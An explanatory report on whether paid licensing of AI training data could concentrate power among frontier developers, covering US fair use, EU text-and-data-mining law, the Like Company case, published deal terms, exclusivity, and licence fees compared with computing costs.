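# Could licensing markets for training data concentrate power among frontier AI developers?

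## Training data, copyright and the ways to get permission

In a licensing market for training data, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) pay for permission to copy text, images, music and other material, or for access to it. The sellers are rights holders, who own the copyright in a work or control access to it, such as newspaper publishers, record companies, photo agencies and online forums. The best-known buyers are the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose models. Developers built their early models largely from material they copied from the web without paying. They now increasingly pay, most often through a private deal between one large buyer and one large seller. If good data becomes expensive, or goes only to companies that can strike such deals, smaller developers may fall behind for reasons unrelated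 to the quality of their work.

How serious that is depends on how much of a model's training data developers have to pay for. That depends partly on how they build models and partly on copyright law, which differs between the United States and the European Union and remains unsettled in both.

### What goes into a model

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers. During training, a program feeds it text, has it predict the next token (a fragment averaging roughly three-quarters of an English word), and adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. Training data is the material used in this process. Copyright matters because the developer needs a copy of all of that material.

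Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which gives outsiders some idea of the quantities involved. The requirement exists partly so that copyright owners and others can exercise their rights, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 75 million books of 100,000 words each. The true figure could be several times that, because the official form offers only three size bands and the highest has no upper limit.

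Anthropic took some of this material from the open web, using public collections such as Common Crawl, a repository of web pages, and its own crawler, ClaudeBot, which it ran from March 2024 to July 2026. The company also reports using commercial licences with rights holders, private datasets from other third parties, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, physical texts that it acquired, and synthetic data, meaning text and images generated by AI models. Developers also pay people to write good answers or to rank a model's attempts. The EU form has no separate line for this commissioned data, though Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data. Google and Meta can also draw on their own platforms, where the public posts video, pictures and text every day.

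The summary gives no proportions, so nobody outside the company can tell from it whether licensed text makes up a tenth of the corpus or a thousandth.

### Training, retrieval and access

Training use means copying content to build or update a model. Retrieval use comes later, when a user asks a question and the system fetches content to help answer it; engineers also call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. A model that finished training in July has no information about the result of a November election, so a chatbot has to look it up. Developers want an enormous body of varied text for training, and any one newspaper is a small part of it. For retrieval, they want the particular article that answers the question, and they want it the same day. A publisher can license either use without the other, so a deal between a publisher and a developer is evidence about training data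 only if it covers training.

Legal permission to copy a work is separate from practical access to it. Paywalls, logins, crawler blocks and the paid interfaces through which platforms release data in bulk all restrict access, whoever owns the copyright. A newspaper from 1880 is out of copyright, but the only good scan may sit in a closed archive. Anyone can read a public blog post, but its author may still have the right to forbid copying. This distinction is important for competition because a change in copyright law would remove only one of the obstacles. Even if every court ruled that training requires no copyright permission, the owner of an archive behind a login could still choose whom to let in.

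Websites list instructions for crawlers in a small file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore them. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (30 October 2026), OpenAI promised to honour a common robots.txt signal that lets a site refuse generative training at several companies at once. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic back the same signal. It governs how companies use content, while other controls determine whether bots can reach a page, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. Even so, the line between training and retrieval is already blurring. At Google, the signal will also cover grounding in the Gemini chatbot, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

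### When a developer needs a licence

A developer needs a copyright licence to copy a work that is still in copyright, unless a legal exception covers the copying. Works whose copyright has expired need no licence, and neither do bare facts, which copyright does not protect. For nearly everything else on the modern web, whether a developer needs a licence depends on whether an exception applies.

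In the United States the exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts judge it by four factors, which *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) explains for non-lawyers. The first is the purpose of the copying, and courts look more favorably on non-commercial uses and on "transformative" ones, which do something new with the work. The second is the kind of work, since factual writing gets less protection than fiction or song. The third is how much the copier took. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, and copying that reduces the owner's sales is harder to defend. Developers argue that training is transformative, but they usually copy whole works, and the resulting model may compete with the people who wrote its training data.

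Judges weigh all four fair use factors together on the facts of each case, and no single factor has to decide the outcome. This makes rulings hard to predict, and whether AI training is fair use remains unsettled. Two federal trial judges have sided with Anthropic and Meta over training on books, but their rulings don't bind other courts. An American developer that buys a licence may therefore be paying to avoid a lawsuit as much as to get data.

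The EU wrote its exception into Directive 2019/790, which lets people copy works for text and data mining. The directive defines this broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers, on tighter terms. The developer must have lawful access to the work, may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and must leave out works whose owners have reserved their rights. For online material, the usual way to reserve them is in a machine-readable form.

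If training counts as text and data mining, commercial training in the EU needs no licence until a rights holder objects, after which the developer must buy one or leave the work out. Stober and Dornis argue that training is not text and data mining, because mining extracts knowledge from a body of data, whereas developers train a generative model to approximate the data closely enough to produce more of the same kind. They acknowledge that the prevailing view in Europe is against them.

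That dispute has now come before the EU's highest court, in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the claim rests on press publishers' special right over online uses of their publications, and that the company does not claim copyright in the articles themselves. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about training. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges before they decide, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026.

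According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Advocate General advised the court to dismiss both training questions as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answered them for completeness, saying that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He was stricter about retrieval. A chatbot's provider may infringe the publishers' right if the chatbot gets round a paywall or similar barrier. The provider may also infringe it if the chatbot's answer reproduces an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, but anyone may repeat the facts.

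*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) identifies two limits on the permission to train in the full text of the Advocate General's opinion. Developers may not take works from plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or break technical protections. They must also respect opt-outs. Robots.txt is an accepted way to opt out, and even a sentence in a site's terms of use could suffice if current crawlers reliably understand it. The Advocate General pointed to the summaries under the AI Act as a way for owners to check whether a developer complied. Judging by Anthropic's summary, that check is weak, because the section on crawled material describes kinds of website and mentions endings such as .com and .org but lists no individual sites.

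The opinion does not bind the court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) says that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. The opinion is also better evidence about the law than about the market. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) counted 34 assertions in it about prices, licensing, traffic and similar matters, 18 of which cite no source. One of the 34 is that a market for training licences already exists.

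Whether the law allows training unless owners object, or forbids it unless they agree, directly affects how many licences a developer must seek. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) compares the EU's opt-out rule with an opt-in rule, under which a developer would need prior permission for every work. Opt-in would give a veto to each of a vast number of owners, and the cost of finding and paying them all could leave the data unused, which economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. The paper estimates that the EU would forgo €942 billion of additional output by 2035 under an opt-in rule. Meta paid for the research and the figure depends on the paper's scenarios, so it deserves little weight, but the argument about vetoes doesn't rely on it. An opt-out rule spares a newcomer most of those negotiations, though the owners who opt out are presumably those with data to sell, so the newcomer would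 still need licences from them.

### What counts as concentration

Concentration here means that only a few companies develop frontier models, new companies find it hard to join them, and the existing companies owe part of their lead to lasting control over something newcomers need, in this case data. Economists call it foreclosure when a company shuts rivals out of such an input.

The last of these features is the one that needs proof. There may be few frontier developers because computing power costs so much or because customers prefer their products, and in either case the market would look the same if all training data were free. The presence of large companies with large data budgets is therefore not enough to show exclusion. To show that licensing is responsible, one would have to find a developer that could otherwise compete but cannot get the data, or an adequate substitute, on terms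 it can afford. The obstacle would also have to last, because a six-month head start on a newspaper archive has some value to the buyer but does not keep competitors out of the market.

Developers far from the frontier can evidently gather text on a very large scale, so quantity seems unlikely to be the obstacle. EU summaries report more than 10 trillion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro family, but also for Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland, and SmolLM3-3B, a very small open model from the company Hugging Face. The summaries don't show whether developers far from the frontier can get text of the same quality, or the particular archives that rights holders sell to a few buyers.

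Some legal scholars still think the danger is real. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in the Like Company case warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, with creators' consent and pay still unresolved. Meta, a frontier developer, paid for research that argues against universal licensing, which is some evidence against this prediction, because a company that expected licence fees to protect it from competitors might be expected to welcome them. The evidence is only suggestive, since Meta might equally prefer cheap data now to protection from competitors later.

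### Bilateral, collective and compulsory licences

The form of licensing also affects how much it favours large developers. In a bilateral deal, one developer and one rights holder negotiate a licence, usually in private. The rights holder decides whom to deal with and at what price, and each new deal requires time and legal work from both sides.

A collective licence is sold by an organisation on behalf of many rights holders. It may be a blanket licence, which covers the organisation's whole repertoire for one fee, however much the buyer uses. If the law extends a collective licence to rights holders who never joined the organisation, usually with a right to opt out, it is called an extended collective licence. A small developer then negotiates once instead of thousands of times, but with a seller that may have no competitor.

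Under a compulsory licence, also called a statutory licence, the law grants permission and a statute or public body sets the price. Rights holders cannot refuse permission or reserve it for one developer, so the main question is whether a newcomer can afford the official price. A levy is further removed from ordinary licensing, because the law imposes a payment on a product or on revenue and shares the proceeds among rights holders, with no licence for each work. The Advocate General observes in the Like Company opinion, in passages that Schrepel cites, that licensing work by work would carry considerable transaction costs, and where such costs are high a tariff may be preferable to bilateral deals.

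## What the deals between AI developers and large rights holders contain

In July 2023 OpenAI licensed part of the text archive of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, in one of the first such deals between a frontier developer and a news organisation. AP also gained access to OpenAI's technology and expertise, but the two did not disclose a price (Associated Press, 2023). The licence ran for two years and let OpenAI use AP stories to help train its models, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strikes deal with the Associated Press* (2026).

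AP has since made four more deals with AI developers, mostly for a different purpose. All four supply material for answering users' questions. In January 2025 Google announced that AP would supply a real-time feed for Gemini. In May 2026 OpenAI made another deal, for AP's vote counts, which it can use in ChatGPT through the 2028 US elections. Anthropic signed just before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. On 30 November AP announced an agreement with Apple that brings AP news to users of the Siri AI assistant, according to the Associated Press's *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026).

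Anthropic's deal with AP attracted attention because the company had previously declined to pay for news, on the view that fair use covered what it took. The only public account of the terms comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the trade magazine Adweek. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, relays their account that Claude users who asked on election night got up-to-the-minute polling data credited to AP. A Chinese summary of the same article, IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), mentions election results instead of polling data, which would be a different product. Neither party had confirmed the terms when the story appeared. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment, and AP would not comment on the record. The price and length of the deal are undisclosed. Ehsan notes that the Adweek article does not mention AP's archive, so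 there is no sign that Anthropic bought training data.

Anthropic might pay for live data because its users' interest in current events can rise sharply. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a sample week before the election were specifically about elections or voting. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to push it into negotiating, which left Claude weak on questions about recent events.

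### Terms of the best-known deals

Most published terms come from press reports and company filings. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) collects 24 major deals with their reported terms, and *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73. The table below draws on both lists and on news coverage of the latest deals.

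| Deal | Price | Length | What the developer gets | Training or retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP–OpenAI, July 2023 | Undisclosed | Two years | Part of AP's text archive | Training |
| Reddit–Google, February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Undisclosed | A continuing feed of users' posts | Both |
| Reddit–OpenAI, May 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Access to posts through Reddit's data interface | Retrieval; training unclear |
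| News Corp–OpenAI, May 2024 | More than $250 million, partly in credits | Five years | Archive and current articles | Both |
| New York Times–Amazon, May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Multi-year | News, recipes and sports coverage | Both |
| Universal–Udio, Warner–Udio and Warner–Suno, October–November 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Recorded music and songs | Training |
| AP–Anthropic, November 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Election-night data | Retrieval |
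| Condé Nast–Meta, reported November 2026 | Undisclosed | Multi-year | Magazine content | Unclear |

OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, is worth about $50 million a year, part of it paid in credits for OpenAI's services. That is roughly half a percent of News Corp's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but it matters more to profit because the articles already exist. Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive who tracks these deals, argues that it could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Meta later agreed to pay News Corp about the same rate, up to $50 million a year for three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that agreement in March 2026, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies,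 2026).

Reddit is a different kind of seller because it does not own the copyright in its users' posts. As Sag (2025) points out in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, it could therefore never sue a developer for infringing that copyright. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for a dependable supply of posts through its data interface, and uses them for both search and training. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Reddit put the total value of its data licences at $203 million, under contracts lasting two to three years. Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had "banked" this sum by early 2024, but most of the money was still to come.

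The New York Times sells content to some AI developers while suing OpenAI. Its deal with Amazon lets the company train models on Times articles and provide summaries of them through Alexa. Kelly also records a $100 million deal between the Times and Google that drew little attention. He thinks the Times sued OpenAI so quickly, at the end of 2023, partly because it already knew from this deal what a technology company would pay.

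In music, licences came out of lawsuits. In June 2024, the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose models generate songs. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the following month. The settlements came with licences for new services trained on authorised music, but the companies did not disclose the prices. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas date a licence from Universal and Warner to start-ups including Suno to 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the litigation then under way.

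Condé Nast's deal with Meta became public only through a leak. Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, told about 5,000 people at an internal meeting about the deal, according to two people who spoke to Davies. A year earlier, Meta had made seven similar deals, including ones with CNN, Fox News and People Inc., to bring publishers' content into its Llama model. An executive at People Inc. called its agreement a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". That implies the fee does not rise with use, but it does not specify whether Meta can use the content for training. More recently, Meta has needed content for its assistant Muse, whose users ask about local news, sport and shopping, so the main purpose of the Condé Nast deal seems more likely to be retrieval than training.

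Company filings disclose some of the prices. Wiley, an academic publisher, reported $23 million from AI licences in a 2025 filing, and the homework-help company Chegg reported $11 million for the first half of that year. Such figures often combine several buyers or mix AI with other income. People Inc., for example, named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors to $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in a single quarter, without saying how much came from each. Filings seldom disclose the terms the seller agreed to, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a developer must delete the material when the licence ends, or whether models it has already trained may stay in use. The contracts would answer these questions, but Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes bilateral deals as confidential, even though they are the most visible part of the market.

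### How common exclusive deals are

Exclusivity is the contract term that could most directly shut out a buyer's competitors, because it would bar the rights holder from selling them the same content. Exclusive licences appear to be rare. Among the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe, they mark only one content licence as exclusive, the one between News Corp and OpenAI. The other two deals they mark as exclusive are a 49% stake in the data-labelling company Scale AI and the purchase of a software company.

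Even the News Corp entry is doubtful. If OpenAI had bought exclusive rights to News Corp's content for five years from May 2024, News Corp could not have licensed it to Meta in 2026. Either the dataset is wrong or the exclusivity was narrower, perhaps limited to a period or kind of use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also state that exclusivity earns sellers a higher price. Their example is News Corp, and Meta's offer to it of up to $50 million a year without exclusivity weakens that example.

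Sellers have openly dealt with more than one buyer. In the list by Jia and colleagues, eight named rights holders or platforms have agreements with at least two named developers: AP, Getty Images, Reddit, Shutterstock, Stack Overflow, Tumblr, Wiley and WordPress. Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, has seven buyers on that list, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. According to Kelly's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, the German publisher Axel Springer licensed its content to both OpenAI and Microsoft. Kelly adds that the Financial Times and The Atlantic, both OpenAI partners, let a company called ProRata license their content to other developers for half the revenue.

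Voorhees's *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News* names the partners in Apple's news programme of November 2026. At least seven of them had already licensed content to OpenAI: AP, The Atlantic, Axios, Condé Nast, The Guardian, Hearst and People Inc., which signed with OpenAI under its former name, Dotdash Meredith. OpenAI evidently had not bought the right to stop them from joining Apple's programme, or no longer had that right.

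This evidence covers only public deals. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, guesses that there are 50 to 100 private deals for each public one, and an unannounced exclusive licence would be hard to detect. A seller's deals with OpenAI, Google and Apple also show that it will sell to giants, but they are weaker evidence that it would sell to a start-up. A few sellers have done so, including Getty Images, which licensed pictures to the video company Runway, and Wiley, which licensed research to a small company called Potato.

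A contract without an exclusivity clause can also tie a seller to one developer as a customer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that a publisher paid partly in credits is likely to build OpenAI's models into its own systems, which makes switching to another supplier costly. The publisher can still sell its articles elsewhere.

### How buying is spread across developers

The lists behind these comparisons differ in method, so their totals are not interchangeable. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas drew on public announcements, company filings and media reports from 2020 to 2025. They charted the flows between sellers and buyers in 78 deals and set out the terms of 24. They distinguish five ways of pricing data:

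- **Per-unit pricing** sets a price for each book, track or minute. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction to Microsoft at $5,000 a title, half of it for the author, and independent musicians got between €0.30 and €2 a track.
- **Aggregate licensing** charges a fixed fee for a period of access to a whole archive or feed, as in the News Corp and Reddit deals. Most of the largest content deals take this form.
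- **Service-based pricing** pays a company to label, clean or check data.
- **Commissioning** pays for new material. Mercor, which hires experts to write training data for AI companies, had annual revenue of around $450 million, more than any content licence in the table brings in.
- **Open commons** are free collections such as Common Crawl, which limit what sellers of similar data can charge.

The paper's table is useful for prices but does not measure the market, because it mixes licences with other transactions. It includes the Scale AI stake and the roughly $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims by authors and book publishers. The companion website, *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, has at least one error. It lists Mercor's $450 million against Microsoft's deal with the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, for which the paper's figure is about $10 million.

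Jia and colleagues compiled their 73 deals from public sources too, and recorded the buyer, seller, type of content and any price. News is the largest category, with 26 deals. Only six deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and 57 have no disclosed price. The known prices sum to $677.3 million in the paper, but that figure combines five years of payments to News Corp with a single year of payments to Reddit, so it is neither an annual figure nor a total of contract values.

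OpenAI is by far the most frequent buyer in this list, with 22 licences. Google has four, Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity have three each, Meta has two, Microsoft has one and Anthropic has none. These counts exclude two of the list's 24 entries for OpenAI, which are lawsuits against it, one from the New York Times and one over code on GitHub. They also exclude two of the six entries for Google, which are agreements that its laboratory DeepMind made with British hospitals in 2016 and 2017.

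Smaller developers have also made deals, but most of them specialise. Midjourney generates images, Stability AI bought music for an audio model, and OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions, has a partnership with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The French company Mistral, which licensed news from Agence France-Presse, is the one clear example of a smaller developer of general-purpose language models buying from a large rights holder. The lack of other clear examples could mean that licences are too expensive for newcomers, but it could also mean that newcomers see no need to buy or don't announce their purchases.

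The third list is Kelly's own, compiled since January 2023 from company announcements and press reports. It held 91 deals when he wrote *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) in June and 99 by September. OpenAI had 24 of the 91, nearly twice as many as either Microsoft or Meta. That is a smaller lead than in the list by Jia and colleagues, which stops in 2025. Meta's run of publisher deals began in December 2025, so some of the difference probably reflects other large companies catching up. Kelly finds no dominant supplier. Shutterstock has the most deals, with seven, followed by Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, with six and Reddit with five.

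All these counts reflect how much companies publicise their deals as well as how many they make. Kelly suspects that OpenAI announces its deals partly to reassure publishers. Anthropic had never announced one when he wrote, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list it among the buyers of Wiley's scientific content, and its summary for EU regulators mentions commercial licences. The gap between OpenAI and its quieter competitors is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the lists. The number of deals is also a poor guide to spending, because most prices are missing. The lists do support the conclusion that the announced buyers are mainly very large companies and that OpenAI bought earlier and more often than the others.

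### From training to retrieval

Kelly's log also shows a change in what developers buy. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. By September 2026, he estimated, training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals. A deal may include training without emphasising it, so the decline may be less steep than it looks.

His count of deals for live access or attribution, under which a chatbot draws on current content and credits the source, is clearer evidence. He found two in 2023, 11 in 2024 (out of 28 deals in total) and 18 in 2025. Halfway through 2026, he projected that the full year would bring 36 deals, 34 of them of this kind. One contract can cover both uses, so developers may still be buying training rights, but a deal for training alone, like AP's first with OpenAI, has become unusual. Apple's programme, as Apple describes it, follows the newer model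 by using past and real-time reporting in Siri AI's answers.

Besides permission to train and access to a reliable feed of content, a licence can include display rights, which let a chatbot show summaries, quotations, logos and links. According to Kelly's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, OpenAI's announcement with The Guardian, for example, concerned current content and the paper's visibility in ChatGPT and did not mention training. That omission is only weak evidence that the contract excludes training, but press releases are often the only evidence available.

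Sag argues that several of these deals are more about dependable access and retrieval than about copyright permission for training. In his view, media companies misread many of the deals when they cite them as proof that developers can license their training data and should therefore have to. His clearest example is Reddit, which has no copyright in its users' posts to license. AP's election deals may be another. Copyright does not protect a bare vote count, so OpenAI presumably bought the speed and accuracy of AP's counting operation for 2026 to 2028.

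His argument does not apply to every deal. HarperCollins licensed its books specifically for training, for three years and only with each author's consent. Amazon's agreement with the Times covers training as well as summaries, and the record companies license music to start-ups for training. A market for training licences exists, but it is smaller than a list of 99 deals would suggest. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, describes the market as largely limited to prominent news publishers and companies such as Getty Images that can assemble large collections.

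Lemley expects retrieval to require more licences than training, because a company that answers questions about the news may need licences from all news sources. If a chatbot cannot read the only newspaper covering a town, it has no good substitute for answering questions about what happened there yesterday. If licensing does put smaller developers at a disadvantage, the recent deals suggest that the disadvantage may be greater in running an assistant that people use for current information than in training a model.

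## How licence fees affect a new developer's chance of entry

A licence fee can keep a new developer out even if the seller will deal with anyone. Most of the largest content deals charge a fixed sum for access to an archive or feed, and that sum does not shrink for a buyer with few customers. An established company can spread it across a large business, while a newcomer must commit the money before it knows whether anyone will want its model. Writing as an investor, Walk (2024) said in *Every time OpenAI cuts a check for training data* that he was comfortable betting on small teams with new approaches, but thought innovation would suffer if they needed nine figures' worth of licences before they could experiment.

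### The entry condition

A new developer has a financial reason to enter only if

**P > F + T**

where P is its expected profit before licensing, F is the total of the licence fees, and T is the cost of negotiating, auditing and integrating the deals, all over the same period. P already allows for computing, staff and the chance that the product fails. A fixed fee is due whether or not the product fails, so it weighs most on risky ventures.

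The cost of arranging licences is easy to overlook because nobody announces it. Peukert argues in ProMarket that large content agreements require specialised teams and substantial capital, which smaller firms cannot afford. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, add the cost of finding out whom to pay. No official registry lists every copyrighted work and its owner. Even when a book is known, it can be unclear whether the author or the publisher controls training rights, because their contract was not written with training in mind. A small developer has to do much the same searching and drafting as a large one.

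Some established companies also need fewer licences. Carrier and Slater point out that Meta's and Google's standard terms let them train on what people post to their services, and that YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users. A start-up would have to buy comparable material, so a general duty to license could add to these companies' advantage even if every seller charged every buyer the same price.

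### Flat fees and percentage fees

The form of a licence fee can matter as much as the fee's level for a new developer's chance of entry. Suppose a catalogue costs every developer $300 million a year. An incumbent with $30 billion of annual revenue would pay 1% of its revenue. An entrant with $50 million would owe six times its revenue, and would need investors who expected extraordinary growth. If the owner instead charged each of them 1% of revenue, the incumbent would still pay $300 million, but the entrant would pay only $500,000.

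The owner would also earn slightly more, $300.5 million instead of $300 million, because the entrant could not have bought at the flat price. But an extra half a million dollars is a weak incentive to negotiate another contract and check another company's accounts. Flat fees could therefore persist even if no one intends to exclude newcomers.

Percentage fees also have drawbacks. They do not reduce T, so an entrant that spent $1 million negotiating and integrating a deal would spend more on that than on the fee itself. They also add up, since thirty owners charging 1% each would take 30% of revenue before the developer had paid for any computing. A company like Google earns most of its money from other products, so the parties would have to agree which revenue counts. Unlike a flat fee, a percentage fee rises with every sale, which gives developers a reason to charge their users more.

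Sellers can vary their fees by buyer or charge per unit. Quartz (2026) reports that what one buyer pays can be many times what another pays, and that prices also differ enormously between publishers and kinds of content. A publisher could offer a start-up a low price, but most prices are secret, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Per-unit prices help a little. At HarperCollins's $5,000 a title, a small developer could license 100 books for $500,000, but it would pay as much per book as Microsoft does.

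*AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reports that AI companies are starting to pay publishers when their content appears in answers. This arrangement is closer to a percentage fee, so a chatbot with few users would owe little. It suits retrieval better than training, because a developer can count the answers that draw on an article but has no comparable way to count how often a model draws on its training data.

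### Consolidation among developers and publishers

Peukert predicts that licensing will leave fewer major developers and fewer major publishers, which he calls "dual consolidation". Only a few developers can afford the fixed costs, and only the largest sellers have the leverage and staff to negotiate directly. Independent journalists, artists and small forums therefore get nothing, even if their material is just as useful.

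He expects harm to creators and harm to small developers to reinforce each other. Creators who see no benefit would put their work behind paywalls or contribute less, shrinking the open web. Small developers that depend on it would end up with worse models, and some would leave the market. The remaining developers could then charge users more and, with fewer rivals bidding, pay less for content. He proposes a statutory licence under which larger firms would pay more.

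The claim that small publishers are left out has some support. Most publishers remain outside the licensing market, according to Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026). People click more often on AI services' links to publishers with agreements, although click-through rates fell for both groups during 2025, from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with agreements and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without. Some of the difference may be because the publishers that get deals are better known. The higher rate brings little traffic so far, because AI services supplied just 0.04% of publishers' external referral traffic.

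There is much less evidence that publishers are consolidating as a result. News Corp's income from OpenAI is about half a percent of its revenue, hardly enough to buy up or drive out smaller newspapers. Intermediaries can also bring small publishers into the market. According to *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible* (Stratton, 2025), Dow Jones, a News Corp subsidiary, has signed AI agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers. This gives small publishers a chance to be paid but leaves them dealing through a much larger competitor, so it only partly answers Peukert.

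Peukert also argues that developers will need to keep buying data because it loses value with age. His evidence is a field experiment on personalised news recommendations, whose benefit vanished after a day and a half without fresh data on each reader's clicks. A reader's interests change much faster than grammar or chemistry, so the experiment is weak evidence of how quickly training text loses value.

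The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett expects weak copyright, rather than licensing, to concentrate the industry. Copyhype (2025), a blog sympathetic to copyright owners, quotes his argument that companies cannot sell data without secure rights to it. Most data would then come from large companies that can fund its production from other businesses, and newcomers would find those companies difficult to copy. The argument has some merit, since a start-up might be able to license a video archive but cannot build a platform like YouTube to obtain one. It would still have to afford the licence, which is the problem Peukert starts from.

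### Licence fees and the cost of computing

Frontier developers spend far more on computing than on any content licence with a known price. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $62 million a day, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of its filing for a stock-market listing. OpenAI pays News Corp about $50 million a year, which is less than Anthropic's computing costs for one day. The illustrative $300 million catalogue would cost about as much as five days of that computing. All the licence prices that Jia and colleagues could find, for every buyer and including several years of some contracts, add up to eleven days of it.

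Licence fees also appear to be a small share of OpenAI's spending. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). If each of the 24 OpenAI deals in Kelly's log cost as much as the News Corp deal, which is probably far too high an estimate for most of them, the total would be $1.2 billion a year, or 3.5% of that spending. Private deals would add an unknown amount.

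Computing commitments for the coming years are larger still. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in Anthropic's filing and says Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a computing bill of about $600 billion and raised the figure to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

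Most start-ups lack the capital to bid for a nine-figure licence like News Corp's, as another ProMarket essay warns, but a start-up that cannot find $50 million a year cannot pay for a frontier model's computing either. For a company with a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, licences at today's prices add little to the cost of entry. Copyhype similarly argues that engineers, chips and electricity cost money too, and nobody calls those payments a threat to competition. Data collected without a licence can also be expensive. Anthropic spent "tens of millions of dollars" scanning books to get a dataset that its competitors lacked.

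The comparison with computing understates the burden of licences in one way, because much of Anthropic's computing presumably serves paying customers, and a newcomer without customers does not need that part. Computing is also easier to buy in small amounts than licences are. Anthropic rents most of the computing it uses and had capital spending of only $482 million in the first half of 2026. A start-up can rent chips for a few weeks, but it can license part of a flat-fee archive only if the seller agrees to divide it.

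Fees therefore matter more to developers further from the frontier. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the cost of the computing needed to train a model from scratch on the order of $10 million. If a developer at that scale needed News Corp's archive, it would pay five times as much for the archive as for the computing.

Total licence spending is also low because developers license so little of what they use. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which comes to about $2 per thousand words. Even so, every model's data would have cost at least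 ten times as much as its training run.

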